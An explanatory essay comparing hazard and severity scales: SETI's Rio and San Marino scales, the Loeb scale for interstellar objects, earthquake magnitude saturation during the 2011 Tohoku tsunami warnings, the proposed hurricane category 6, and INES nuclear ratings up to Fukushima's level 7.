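Each two-point increase in J means a tenfold increase in probability, so a J of 10 means certainty, 8 means a 10% chance and 6 means 1%. Forgan and colleagues chose logarithmic steps to distinguish slightly interesting claims from hopeless ones, since almost every real claim is very improbable. They also subtract a point from A if the people claiming the discovery had predicted that such a phenomenon would reveal aliens, because people "often see what they want to see".

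Forgan, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Rebuttal to: "Deconstructing the Rio Scale"*, apply the formula to fast radio bursts, which are brief, powerful flashes from other galaxies. Some scientists had suggested that alien transmitters might produce them. The scores are Q = 2, A = 9, B = 10 and C = 4, so J is 3, δ is 10^(−3.5), or about 0.0003, and R is 0.0006. Keeping the other scores and changing only C shows how the rating falls with credibility:

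| What experts conclude about the cause | C | J | δ | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The signal contains an obviously intelligent message | 10 | 9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Only alien technology makes sense | 9 | 8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| No known natural or human cause fits | 7 | 6 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Only a rare or poorly understood cause fits | 4 | 3 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 |
| A common cause fits | 2 | 1 | 0.00003 | 0.00006 |

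Rounded to a whole number, every row but the first is 0.

The published scores do not quite match the questionnaire. The questionnaire uses today's fast radio bursts as its example of a phenomenon with full marks for repeatability, which would make A 10. Its answers for a source in another galaxy that is not communicating and doesn't know about us add up to a Q of 0, not 2. With Q at 0, R is 0 however strong the evidence, so proof of a civilisation in a distant galaxy would get the same rating as a hoax. Forgan and colleagues ask researchers to publish Q, J and δ alongside R, which would show the difference, although a headline has room for only one of these numbers.

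They consider R = 0 perhaps the most useful value, because it lets scientists dismiss a bogus claim quickly. The scale is less useful to specialists. *Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1* (2021) applies it to a radio signal that turned out to look like human interference, with A = 6, B = 8 and C = 1. These give J = −5, which the calculator evidently treats as 0, since it gave a credibility of 0.00001. R was 0, and the paper criticizes the scale for revealing little about such signals, because it separates scores between 0 and 1 so poorly.

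Traphagan (2019), in *Deconstructing the Rio Scale*, criticises the scale from a social scientist's point of view. He mainly objects to the wording attached to the numbers, such as the claim that a Q of 10 means everyday life will change forever, and argues that these interpretations come entirely from the experiences of the scientists who wrote them. Forgan and colleagues reply that this is "certainly true" and had seemed too obvious to mention, because journalists who ask why a finding matters want the scientist's own opinion. That is a fair account of an interview, but readers may mistake a number calculated with a formula for a measurement.

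### The San Marino scale

Some astronomers want to send messages to other civilisations as well as listen for them. Others think this is reckless, since nobody knows who might receive them. Almár proposed the San Marino scale in 2005 to rate how much a transmission exposes the Earth, and according to the IAA SETI Permanent Committee's *The San Marino Scale*, the committee adopted it in 2007. Shuch and Almár (2007), in *Shouting in the Jungle*, give the formula:

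SMI = I + C

I is the signal's intensity compared with the Sun's radiation at the same frequency and over the same bandwidth. A signal as strong as the Sun's gets 0, and each tenfold increase adds a point, up to 5. C describes the character of the transmission:

| C | Character of the transmission |
|---|---|
| 1 | A beacon without a message, such as a radar beam |
| 2 | A sustained message not aimed at any star |
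| 3 | A special signal aimed at chosen stars at a chosen time |
| 4 | A continuous broadband message |
| 5 | A reply to aliens who do not yet know about us |

The Arecibo radio telescope sent what Scientific American's *The Arecibo Message, Earth's First Interstellar Transmission, Turns 50* calls the most powerful known interstellar message, on 16 November 1974. It consisted of 1,679 bits and lasted nearly three minutes, according to Astronomy's *Nov. 16, 1974* (2025). That is about 10 bits a second, slow enough to fit into a band roughly 10 hertz wide. Its San Marino rating follows in three steps:

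- **Intensity.** Along the beam, the signal was as bright as a transmitter radiating about 20 trillion watts in every direction. In the same narrow band, a body with the Sun's size and surface temperature radiates about 2,000 watts. The message was ten billion times brighter, which would make I equal to 10, but the scale stops at 5. The real Sun is about ten times brighter than this at radio frequencies, which makes no difference to the result.
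- **Character.** The telescope aimed the message at a star cluster, M13, at a planned time, so C is 3.
- **Total.** 5 + 3 = 8.

Shuch and Almár suggest that regulators could ignore transmissions rated 1 or 2 and might restrict those rated 9 or 10. Those in between, including the Arecibo message, would need individual decisions. An asteroid-tracking radar beam of the same strength as the Arecibo message would get 5 + 1 = 6.

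The scale has no term for distance. M13 is about 25,000 light-years away, so the message will take about 25,000 years to get there. The same message aimed at a star four light-years away would also score an 8.

### Who might be listening

Both terms of the San Marino formula depend on guesses about the listener. An early version compared signals with the Earth's radio background. Shuch and Almár later compared them with the Sun instead, because a listener about three light-years away would need a dish about 45 kilometres wide to separate the Earth from the Sun at a typical search frequency. They concede that an advanced civilisation might manage this. Such a civilisation could still notice a signal with an intensity of 0.

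The character term assumes that a message reveals more than a beacon, but a distant listener may detect a message without being able to read it, which makes it in effect a beacon. *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate* (2011) estimates the range of Cosmic Call 1, a later message to the stars. Listeners with telescopes like ours could detect its energy from 108 light-years away but could read it only within 3. With a much larger telescope, on the scale of the planned Square Kilometre Array, the distances would be 648 and 19 light-years.

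The formula also doesn't account for whether anyone is there or whether they are dangerous. Shuch and Almár describe a committee split between people who fear predators and people who expect benevolent neighbours, and say that their scale measures only exposure, so both camps could accept an 8 for the Arecibo message and still disagree about the danger.

Adding the two terms is also a problem because it makes one step of character worth exactly a tenfold increase in power. Shuch and Almár admit that they have no analytical basis for putting numbers on character, and defend the categories only as a ranking. In *Correcting for Interdependence of Terms in the San Marino Scale*, Shuch and Riggs (2008) found a strong negative correlation between the terms, although the sum is statistically valid only if the terms are independent. Shuch therefore proposed a correction a year after the committee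 adopted the scale.

### The Loeb scale and 3I/ATLAS

Astronomers have confirmed three objects from other star systems: 'Oumuamua in 2017, Borisov in 2019 and 3I/ATLAS in July 2025. The survey that discovered 3I/ATLAS also found 2024 YR4. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile may soon find one such object every few months. In July 2025 Avi Loeb, a Harvard astrophysicist who had argued that 'Oumuamua might be artificial, suggested a scale for these objects. *The Loeb Scale* (Eldadi, Tenenbaum and Loeb, 2025) presented it in August.

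Levels 0 and 1 of the Loeb scale are for objects that look natural, and levels 2 and 3 are for increasingly serious anomalies. At level 4 the anomalies include possible signs of technology. Levels 5 to 7 mean suspected technology, and levels 8, 9 and 10 mean confirmed technology that will miss the Earth, cause regional damage or cause global damage, respectively. The scale ranks objects by artificiality first and danger second, so an ordinary comet certain to devastate the planet would be a 0.

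Eldadi and colleagues rated Borisov 0 and both 'Oumuamua and 3I/ATLAS 4. They gave several reasons for the 3I/ATLAS rating:

- Its orbit lies within 5 degrees of the plane of the Earth's orbit, which they give a 0.2% chance of happening at random.
- It would pass unusually close to Venus, Mars and Jupiter, for which they give a chance of 0.005%.
- It seemed to be about 20 kilometres across, and astronomers should have seen a million smaller objects before one of that size.
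- It had a visible cloud of dust, but no gas had shown up in its spectrum.

They stress that level 4 does not imply an artificial origin and is a reason for intensive observation.

The rating is doubtful even by the scale's own rules. An object must meet all the criteria up to level 3 in sequence, including an acceleration that gravity and escaping gas cannot explain. 'Oumuamua showed an unusual acceleration, but the case for 3I/ATLAS includes none. The percentages are also hard to interpret because the researchers calculated them after seeing the orbit, and every path through the Solar System has some feature that would have been very unlikely in advance.

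Other astronomers objected to the scale itself. *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* (2025) supports looking for signs of technology on interstellar objects and recommends a broad search for anomalies, but calls a dedicated scale "premature". Trivedi and Loeb continued to develop the scale. They tried to express its levels mathematically in *Quantitative Mapping of the Loeb Scale* (September 2025), and in *Evolving the Loeb Scale* (December 2025) they presented a version that updates an object's rating in real time. A formula can make ratings repeatable, but it cannot show that the anomalies are weighted correctly.

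Later evidence weakens the case for 3I/ATLAS's level 4 rating. Space Daily's *3I/ATLAS is only the third confirmed interstellar object ever detected* (2026) reports that the James Webb Space Telescope found the cloud around it to be unusually rich in carbon dioxide, so the missing gas is no longer an anomaly. ESA's *Comet 3I/ATLAS* describes an icy object releasing dust and gas. By the standard that gave Borisov a 0, 3I/ATLAS would now probably be a 0 or a 1. The 4 never had any official standing, since it came from the researchers who created the scale and were still proposing that the International Astronomical Union adopt it. In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Where is the 3I/ATLAS Now?* (2026) still had a Harvard physicist's alien probe claim in its headline, although it also reported that NASA dismissed the claim.

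### Calibration without past events

Forgan and colleagues describe the calibration of Rio 2.0 as a "chicken-and-egg" problem. Researchers need to use the scale widely to find out where they disagree, but they have little reason to use it until someone has calibrated it. The designers tried it on fictional signals and got similar scores, which they admit is not surprising, since they had all helped write it. They recommend asking other people to score the same signals, which would show whether raters agree but not whether they are right.

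The scales can also be tested on past false alarms, such as pulsars, which were briefly candidates for alien signals before astronomers understood them. Ratings for such cases on a good scale should fall to 0 as the evidence comes in. But this tests only the bottom of the scale, so a scale that rated everything 0 would pass.

The probabilities are even harder to check. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about ten of them. A J of 8 also means a 10% chance that a claim is true, but nobody can check whether one in ten such claims would prove true because no detection has been confirmed. The upper Torino levels have never been used, but craters and the Chelyabinsk explosion show what impacts do, and astronomers can check whether an asteroid arrives where they predicted.

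Eldadi and colleagues argue that unused levels are still worth having because they give people in an emergency exercise a shared vocabulary and stop institutions from treating a long uneventful period as proof that nothing will happen. The vocabulary argument is good because it doesn't require the numbers to be accurate. Eldadi and colleagues also credit Torino's high levels with prompting billions of dollars of spending on planetary defence, but they don't show that the levels caused it. The formal response to the asteroid 2024 YR4 depended on its impact probability and size rather than its Torino level.

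The raters' own interests matter more because there is no record to correct their ratings. SETI researchers benefit from public excitement but lose credibility when a claim collapses, so their bias could go either way. To counter this, Rio 2.0 deducts a point when people find what they predicted, which cuts credibility by a factor of about three, and calls for a second score from an independent team. Eldadi and colleagues wanted an international working group to validate their criteria, but published their own ratings first. Loeb had first suggested the scale in an essay about 3I/ATLAS. The criteria for level 4 include an orbit aligned with those of the planets and a path that favours the inner planets. 3I/ATLAS was then rated 4 partly because of these two features, so it was not an independent test of the scale.

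## Earthquake magnitudes and hurricane categories: open and closed top levels

Earthquakes and hurricanes happen every year, so scientists can check their scales against real events. Earthquake magnitude has no highest value, although the first magnitude scales turned out to have an upper limit, which seismologists removed in the 1970s. The Saffir-Simpson hurricane scale, by contrast, ends at category 5, which covers every storm with winds of at least 157 mph (252 km/h). Some climate scientists now ask whether it needs a category 6.

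### Why Richter's magnitude stops growing

Charles Richter devised the first earthquake magnitude scale in the 1930s for southern California. He took the largest swing on a standard seismograph, corrected it for distance and used its logarithm, so a swing ten times as large added one point. The US Geological Survey's *Moment magnitude, Richter scale* explains that this "local magnitude" is strictly valid only for certain wave frequencies and distances. Seismologists later added body-wave magnitude, based on waves that travel through the Earth, and surface-wave magnitude, based on waves that travel along its surface.

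The formulas for local, body-wave and surface-wave magnitude have no maximum, but all three scales have one in practice. Hanks and Kanamori (1979), in *A Moment Magnitude Scale*, put it near 7 for the first two and at about 8.3 for surface-wave magnitude. Local magnitudes already begin to lose resolution above about 5.5, according to the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network's *Magnitude and Intensity*.

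Local magnitude has a ceiling because it is based on the height of waves that take about one second per cycle. A rupture runs along a large fault for many seconds or even minutes, and each patch sends out its own short waves as it breaks. The height of those waves depends on how violently a single patch breaks, not on how many patches break, so past a certain size, a bigger earthquake produces more short waves but hardly any taller ones.

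The additional size shows up in slower waves, which take tens or hundreds of seconds per cycle. Surface-wave magnitude uses slower waves than local magnitude, so it saturates at a higher magnitude. The 1952 Kern County earthquake, one of California's largest, had a local magnitude of 7.2 and a surface-wave magnitude of 7.7.

Hanks and Kanamori note that the strongest acceleration about 10 kilometres from a fault levels off for the same reason. A saturated magnitude may therefore still be a fair guide to the hardest jolt a building beside the fault will get, but it is a poor guide to how wide an area will shake or how much seabed will move and cause a tsunami.

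### Measuring the rupture instead

Hanks and Kanamori's solution was to base magnitude on the physical size of the rupture. Seismologists call this size the seismic moment, M0:

M0 = rigidity of the rock × area that slipped × average slip

They can estimate it from very slow waves, or from how far the ground moved. The magnitude is then:

M = ⅔ log10(M0) − 10.7

with M0 in dyne-centimetres, a small unit of force times distance. The constants keep the new numbers close to the old ones. Kanamori had estimated that an earthquake radiates energy equal to about M0 divided by 20,000. An older formula linked energy, in ergs, to surface-wave magnitude: log E = 1.5M + 11.8. Putting the two together gives log M0 = 1.5M + 16.1, which is the magnitude formula turned round. The result agrees with the older scales across the range where they work, and continues upwards where they stop.

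Suppose a fault surface 500 kilometres long and 200 kilometres wide slips by an average of 13 metres, in rock with a typical rigidity of 3 × 10^11 dynes per square centimetre. The area is 10^15 square centimetres and the slip is 1,300 centimetres, so the seismic moment, M0, is 3.9 × 10^29 dyne-centimetres. Its logarithm is 29.6, two-thirds of that is 19.7, and subtracting 10.7 gives a magnitude of 9.0.

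Each whole step in magnitude multiplies the seismic moment by about 32, and two steps multiply it by 1,000. The formula has no upper limit, but the size of the Earth's faults limits how large an earthquake can be. Hanks and Kanamori suggest that California may be unable to produce an earthquake much larger than magnitude 8, because its faults break only to a depth of 15 to 20 kilometres and for at most a few hundred kilometres along their length.

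### The Tohoku earthquake of 2011

Saturation had serious consequences on 11 March 2011, when an earthquake of about this size struck off Japan's Tohoku coast. A tsunami can reach Japan within minutes, so forecasters there issue a first warning about three minutes after the shaking starts. They base it on a magnitude calculated quickly from waves of up to about five seconds per cycle. Moment magnitude takes about 15 minutes, because it needs ten minutes of recordings.

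The Japan Meteorological Agency's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013) reports that the quick method gave a magnitude of 7.9. This looked right because researchers had expected an earthquake of magnitude 7 to 8 in that region. The agency's final moment magnitude was 9.0. By Hanks and Kanamori's formula, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake has about 45 times the moment of a 7.9.

The first warning forecast waves of 6 metres in Miyagi Prefecture and 3 metres in Iwate and Fukushima. The slower calculation failed too, because the shaking exceeded the range of most of the sensitive seismometers in Japan. A buoy off Iwate recorded a sudden rise in the sea 24 minutes after the earthquake. The agency then raised its forecast for Miyagi to more than 10 metres, and did the same for Iwate 17 minutes later. Surveyors found traces of waves up to 16 metres high around one gauge in Iwate. Around 20,000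 people died or went missing. The agency thinks the low forecasts may have led some people to trust their seawalls, and possibly delayed evacuation.

Since March 2013 the agency has checked whether the quick magnitude could be too low. If so, it assumes the largest earthquake expected in the area, and its first warning describes the coming wave as "Huge" instead of giving a height. It gives heights about 15 minutes later. Scientific American's *Japan's Tsunami Warning System Drops Wave-Height Estimates* reported that experts disagreed about the plan when it was a draft. Fumihiko Imamura, who had worked on the draft, supported leaving out numbers for the biggest earthquakes, though he said it was "like going back 20 years". Koji Fujima, who studies how tsunamis travel, questioned how useful it was to hear within three minutes only that a huge wave was coming, though that is probably enough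 for someone standing on a beach.

### What an earthquake's magnitude leaves out

Even a correct magnitude doesn't measure damage at a particular place, so seismologists use intensity scales for that. CUNY's *Measuring Earthquakes* explains that the Mercalli scale uses what residents felt and what happened to nearby structures.

The earthquake that wrecked San Francisco in 1906 had a moment magnitude of only about 7.7. Hanks and Kanamori mention a list of three dozen larger earthquakes between 1904 and 1969, few of which are nearly as famous. An official deciding where to send rescue teams needs a map of intensities more than a more accurate magnitude.

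### The case for a category 6

The US National Hurricane Center introduced the Saffir-Simpson scale in the early 1970s. It originally covered wind, air pressure and storm surge, which is seawater that a storm pushes ashore. Its designers left category 5 without an upper limit mainly because they thought that wind, surge and rain together would by then flatten any structure. In 2010 the center limited the scale to wind, measured as the highest one-minute average at a height of 10 metres. This weakened the original reason for stopping at 5, since wind alone does not flatten everything at 157 mph, where category 5 now begins.

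*The growing inadequacy of an open-ended Saffir-Simpson hurricane wind scale* (Wehner and Kossin, 2024) describes a hypothetical category 6 for winds above 192 mph (309 km/h). Five of the 197 category 5 storms between 1980 and 2021 would have qualified, all since 2013: Haiyan, Patricia, Meranti, Goni and Surigae. Patricia, the strongest, reached 215 mph (345 km/h) off Mexico in 2015. CBS News notes that this is nearly 60 mph above the minimum for category 5. That is slightly more than the 56 mph between the minimums for categories 1 and 4.

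Two more recent storms came close. Melissa, which hit Jamaica in October 2025 and killed 95 people across the region, peaked at 190 mph (306 km/h), according to The Watchers' *Post-season NHC report finds Melissa tied for strongest Atlantic hurricane* (2026). That equals the Atlantic record, so no known Atlantic hurricane has reached the proposed category. Typhoon Champi, the strongest storm of 2026 up to 20 October according to The Weather Network's *296 km/h* (2026), reached 296 km/h, 13 km/h below the threshold.

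Melissa also shows how much a category 6 rating would depend on small differences in measured wind speed. Meteorologists record peak winds in steps of 5 knots. Melissa's 190 mph is 165 knots, and the next step, 170, would have made it a category 6. The National Hurricane Center first settled on a lower figure and confirmed the 190 mph only four months after the storm, according to ClickOrlando's *190 mph Hurricane Melissa now tied for strongest Atlantic hurricane on record* (2026). Other storms' peaks are even less certain. Mersereau (2026) notes in *345 km/h* that no aircraft flew into Haiyan and that satellites may have underestimated its winds.

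Wehner and Kossin's main argument is that warmer seas give storms more energy, and that the theoretical maximum wind that local conditions allow has been rising. In their data, which run from 1979 to 2019, the chance that this maximum exceeds the category 6 threshold was 2.6 times as high in the second half as in the first. With 2°C of warming above pre-industrial levels, they expect the risk of category 6 storms to rise by about half near the Philippines and to double in the Gulf of Mexico. Kossin told Eos, in *We've already seen category 6 hurricanes*, that "category 5 underestimates actual risk".

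The historical record offers weaker support. It contains eight western Pacific storms from 1955 to 1966 with winds above the category 6 threshold, but the methods of that time greatly overestimated wind speeds. The recent cluster of such storms is unprecedented only after correcting for this error. Three climate models also produce more category 6 storms in a warmer world, although Wehner and Kossin warn against taking any of these projections too literally.

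Adding a category 6 would probably do little for evacuation, because category 5 already means catastrophe. Contant (2024) summarises the National Hurricane Center's description: a high percentage of framed homes destroyed, power cuts lasting weeks or even months, and most of the area uninhabitable for just as long. People who ignore that warning are unlikely to respond to a category 6, and officials will already have ordered everyone at risk to leave. This argument does not apply to the other use Wehner and Kossin have in mind, which is to make the public aware that the strongest storms are getting stronger. They write that they are not proposing to change the scale, and that detailed sociological research should come before any change.

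### Wind categories and deaths from water

Adding a sixth category would not fix a more serious fault, which is that the categories are based on wind speed rather than on water. Wehner and Kossin cite a study of deaths from Atlantic storms in the United States that attributed 49% to storm surge, 27% to flooding from rain and only 8% directly to wind.

Hurricane Katrina was a category 3 when it caused more than 1,800 deaths in 2005, mostly through flooding. Florence came ashore in 2018 as a category 1, and its floods killed 55 people. The National Hurricane Center publishes separate forecasts of surge and rain, but people seem to pay most attention to the category. In Live Science's *'Now is the time': Hurricane category 6 could be introduced*, the hurricane researcher Jennifer Collins calls it "incredibly dangerous" that people aren't concerned when they hear "category 1". Collins and colleagues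 surveyed residents about Hurricane Sally, a category 2 that brought about 30 inches of rain, and some said they usually leave only for a category 3 or above.

Collins and others have proposed a replacement, the Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale. It gives wind, surge and rain a category from 1 to 5 each and combines them by three rules:

- The overall category is never lower than the highest of the three.
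- If two hazards share a category of 3 or more, the overall category is one higher.
- The maximum is 6, for storms with two 5s, or with two 4s and a 5.

Invented storms from a test of the scale, each modelled on a real one, show how much the ratings can change:

| Modelled on | Wind | Surge | Rain | Existing category | Proposed category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertha (1996) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
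| Florence (2018) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Katrina (2005) | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Wilma (2005) | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

The existing scale puts the storm like Florence below the one like Bertha, and the proposed scale corrects this. Its category 6 also differs from Wehner and Kossin's, since a storm can reach it without exceptional wind. However, the overall number no longer shows which hazard to prepare for. People facing a 5 could need boarded windows or sandbags, so the three separate categories have to appear next to the overall number. The new scale would also have raised the ratings of 70% of the hurricanes that made landfall between 1996 and 2018 by at least one category.

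### Testing the new categories on the public

In *An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system*, Mol, Bloemendaal and colleagues (2025) showed 4,000 residents of US coastal states warnings about ten invented hurricanes. Half saw the existing category and half saw the proposed one. Everyone saw the forecast wind speed, surge height and rainfall, but only the group with the new scale saw a category for each hazard. Within each half, some saw only text and others also saw a graphic. Adding the graphic made no significant difference to whether people planned to evacuate.

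After each warning, participants named the storm's main hazard. The group with the new scale averaged 3.7 correct answers out of 10, much better than the other group's 1.3, but both scores were low. Someone who answered "rainfall" every time would have scored 4, according to the researchers' list of main hazards. The scores were low partly because the marking was strict, even though several storms had more than one serious hazard. With more flexible marking, the average across both groups doubled from 2.5 to 5, and the group with the new scale still did better.

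Participants also rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to evacuate. For the four storms that the new scale put at least two categories higher than the old one, the average rating was 4.3 with the new scale and 4.1 with the old. The difference is statistically significant but small, perhaps because people who read "31 inches of rain" were already inclined to leave.

For the two storms that had the same category on both scales, a 2 and a 3, the average fell from 3.1 with the old scale to 2.7 with the new one. Mol and colleagues had expected no difference, and the drop was bigger than the gain for the dangerous storms. They suggest that people find a surge of 8 feet alarming until they see it labelled as only a category 2. If the people who stay are safe, the drop prevents needless journeys. But the researchers want further work on category 3, because many people use it as their threshold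 for leaving.

The researchers nevertheless conclude that the new scale leads to better decisions, and they urge forecasters to consider adopting it. The evidence that it improves understanding is strong, but the evidence on evacuation is mixed. Participants only said what they would do in imaginary storms, where they had no traffic, hotel bills or pets to consider. Some of the researchers had helped design the scale, although the team registered its hypotheses and methods before collecting the data, which left little room to pick favourable results.

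### When the top level needs to be open

A scale with no top level is most useful for comparing events. Seismologists could not rank the great earthquakes properly until they had a number that kept rising with the size of the rupture. Hurricane researchers already have such a number in wind speed. Wehner and Kossin used it to count their five storms, and engineers and insurers can use it too.

For a public warning, the top level can be closed once the response has reached its maximum. The first forecasts in Tohoku stopped short of that point. Someone behind a 5-metre seawall might reasonably stay put for a 3-metre wave but not for a 10-metre one, so the saturated magnitude hid a difference that could affect the decision to evacuate. Above 10 metres the advice doesn't change, and Japan's current warnings have no higher class. The same test applies to level 7 on the international scale for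 nuclear events and to the upper safety levels that some AI developers named before defining them.

A family in a flood zone under a category 5 hurricane warning has no stronger response than leaving. Under a category 1 warning, it may not know that it should leave, so a rating for water would probably change more decisions than a sixth category for wind.

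## The international scale for nuclear events (INES)

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) uses levels from 0 to 7 to rate accidents and safety failures involving radiation. An INES rating describes something that has already gone wrong, whereas a Torino level concerns an impact that will probably never happen. INES also covers near misses, so an event can be rated even if it harmed nobody.

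Experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency developed INES in 1990, after several accidents in the 1980s had drawn worldwide attention. They built on similar scales in France and Japan, and more than 60 countries now take part. The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) sets out the rules and works through dozens of examples:

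| Level | Official name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below scale | One of four backup generators fails a routine test |
| 1 | Anomaly | A member of the public receives more than the annual dose limit |
| 2 | Incident | A member of the public receives more than 10 millisieverts |
| 3 | Serious incident | Radiation burns a worker's hand |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Radiation kills one person |
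| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Kyshtym, 1957 |
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986 |

The designers wanted each level to be about ten times as severe as the one below. The scale covers only civil uses of radiation. It excludes sabotage and accidents unrelated to radiation, such as a worker's fatal fall at a nuclear plant.

### The three criteria

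Raters score an event separately on its effects on people and the environment, the loss of barriers inside the plant, and the weakening of defence in depth. The highest of the three scores becomes the event's rating.

For smaller events, raters judge the effect on people by the dose and the number of people who received it. If 15 members of the public each receive 20 millisieverts, the dose alone puts the event at level 2, and it moves up to level 3 because it affected at least ten people. For large releases, raters use the amount of radioactive material that escaped, because a prompt evacuation can keep doses low even after a severe accident. A rating based on doses alone would then make the accident look minor.

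The second criterion covers damage that stays inside a major facility. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, more than 10% of the reactor's fuel melted, but the containment held, and nobody outside the plant could have received more than 0.8 millisieverts. The accident had very little effect on the public, but it was rated level 5 because more than a few per cent of the fuel had melted. Level 5 is also the highest rating for damage inside a plant, which became important at Fukushima.

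Defence in depth means having several safeguards, so that the failure of one does not cause an accident. Cynthia Jones of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told Scientific American, in *Nuclear Mishap or Meltdown?*, that this criterion covers how the safeguards performed and how close the event came to causing a problem. An event can be rated no higher than 3 on this criterion.

### Converting a release into iodine

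Physicists measure radioactive material in becquerels, and a terabecquerel (TBq) is a trillion of them. But a terabecquerel of plutonium is far more dangerous to breathe in than a terabecquerel of iodine. Raters therefore multiply the amount of each substance by a factor that converts it into the equivalent amount of iodine-131, a common product of reactor accidents. The factor is 20 for strontium-90, 40 for caesium-137, 10,000 for plutonium-239 and effectively zero for noble gases such as xenon.

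The official definitions are deliberately vague, because early estimates of a release are rough. Level 7, for example, begins at "several tens of thousands" of terabecquerels. To keep countries consistent, the IAEA suggests boundaries of 500 TBq between levels 4 and 5, 5,000 between 5 and 6, and 50,000 between 6 and 7. Three of its worked examples closely match famous accidents, although it does not name them:

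| Accident | Estimated release | Iodine equivalent | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windscale, 1957 | 500–700 TBq of iodine-131, 20–40 of caesium-137 | 1,300–2,300 TBq | 5 |
| Kyshtym, 1957 | 1,000 TBq of strontium-90, 13 of caesium-137 | 20,500 TBq | 6 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 1.8 million TBq of iodine-131, 85,000 of caesium-137, 10,000 of strontium-90 | 5.4 million TBq | 7 |

In the Chernobyl calculation, caesium accounts for 3.4 million of the 5.4 million TBq, although the reactor released about 21 times as much iodine. The total is more than 100 times the minimum for level 7. INES stops at level 7, much as the hurricane scale stops at category 5. If the steps of ten continued, level 8 would begin at 500,000 TBq and level 9 at 5 million, so Chernobyl would be a 9.

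### Rating a near miss

Most failures at nuclear plants release nothing. If only actual harm counted, they would all be rated 0, and the public could not tell a faulty switch from a narrow escape. For a reactor that is running, raters first ask whether something happened that the safety systems had to deal with, such as a loss of power. If it did, they use this grid:

| State of the safeguards | Expected challenge (more than once in 100 years) | Possible challenge | Unlikely challenge (less than once in 10,000 years) |
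|---|---|---|---|
| Fully working | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| At the minimum for normal operation | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Below that, but adequate | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Inadequate | An accident | An accident | An accident |

One of the manual's examples, based on a real event, begins with a fire in the turbine building of a heavy-water reactor. The fire destroyed so many cables that the plant lost all electrical power. Operators had shut the reactor down, but the fuel was still producing heat. They used diesel-driven fire pumps to feed water to the steam generators, while the reactor's own coolant circulated naturally, without pumps. The rating takes four steps:

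- Nobody was hurt and nothing escaped, so the first two criteria give 0.
- The plant's safety analysis classed such a loss of power as possible, which puts the event in the middle column.
- Cooling was just adequate, because it relied on pumps that were not part of the normal safety systems. The grid therefore gives 2 or 3.
- The raters chose 3, because no safety systems were available, many instruments had failed, and any of several further failures could have caused an accident.

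The grid resembles a risk matrix, except that a rare challenge can mean a higher rating than a common one, because if a challenge that was supposed to be very unlikely has happened, the plant's efforts to prevent it have failed. A second grid covers safeguards that were broken when no challenge occurred, and it gives a lower rating if the challenge they guard against is rare. Four backup generators out of order for a month would probably be rated level 3, because a plant can expect to lose outside power at some point. Missing protection against an unlikely event would be level 1.

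Raters can raise an event's basic rating by one level for bad procedures, a poor safety culture or a fault that could disable several safeguards at once. In one example, a voltage surge stopped two of a plant's four backup generators from supplying power. Raters raised the event from 1 to 2 because the surge could easily have affected all four.

A better-known near miss came to light in March 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Corrosion had eaten through more than six inches of steel. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* reports that workers found the hole by chance during another repair, and that only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed to hold back the pressure, was still doing so. The NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident* notes that the hole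 caused no problems while the reactor was running. The NRC nevertheless rated the event 3, as the Japanese nuclear encyclopedia ATOMICA (2004) records.

INES rates near misses under its defence-in-depth criterion, which goes no higher than level 3. Scales for harm caused by AI generally have no such criterion. But the limit of 3 can mislead people who read INES as a scale of danger, because a plant that was one failure away from a meltdown ranks below a hospital where radiation killed a visitor. A near miss and a burned hand can also both be rated 3, so the public needs to know which criterion produced the number.

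### Fukushima from level 4 to level 7

The tsunami of 11 March 2011 flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and disabled its backup generators. Cooling failed, and the fuel in three reactors began to melt. Jeff Merrifield, a former NRC commissioner, lists the first ratings in *Was Fukushima Rated Correctly on INES?* (2011). On 13 March, the day after an explosion at unit 1, a Japanese agency rated that unit's accident a 4. The next day, the French nuclear regulator argued for a 5 or 6.

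On 18 March Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) provisionally rated units 1, 2 and 3 at level 5 each. It rated unit 4, where the spent fuel pool had lost its cooling, at level 3. World Nuclear News' *Fukushima moved to Level 7* (2011) counts eight separate ratings for the Daiichi plant and its neighbour, Daini. The public would have found it hard to form a single picture of the disaster from them.

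NISA had based its ratings of 5 on damage to the reactor cores. Damage inside a plant cannot produce a rating above 5, so more melted fuel would not have raised them. To assign a higher rating, NISA needed an estimate of the release. In a report dated 25 March, Greenpeace (2011) applied the manual's iodine method to the accident before NISA had produced an estimate.

NISA announced a provisional level 7 on 12 April, in METI's *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011). (METI is the industry ministry, which NISA belonged to.) The announcement included two estimates, in terabecquerels:

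| | NISA | Nuclear Safety Commission | Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iodine-131 | 130,000 | 150,000 | 1.8 million |
| Caesium-137 | 6,100 | 12,000 | 85,000 |
| Caesium as iodine (× 40) | 240,000 | 480,000 | 3.4 million |
| Total | 370,000 | 630,000 | 5.2 million |

NISA based its total on an analysis of what had happened inside the reactors, while the Nuclear Safety Commission, a government panel, worked backwards from radiation measured outside them. The two totals differ by a factor of 1.7, but even the lower one is more than seven times the minimum for level 7, so both methods lead to the same rating.

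The new rating also treated the three reactors as one event, while unit 4 kept its separate rating of 3. Combining the reactors did not by itself cause the increase. If each had released a third of NISA's total, each would still have been rated 7.

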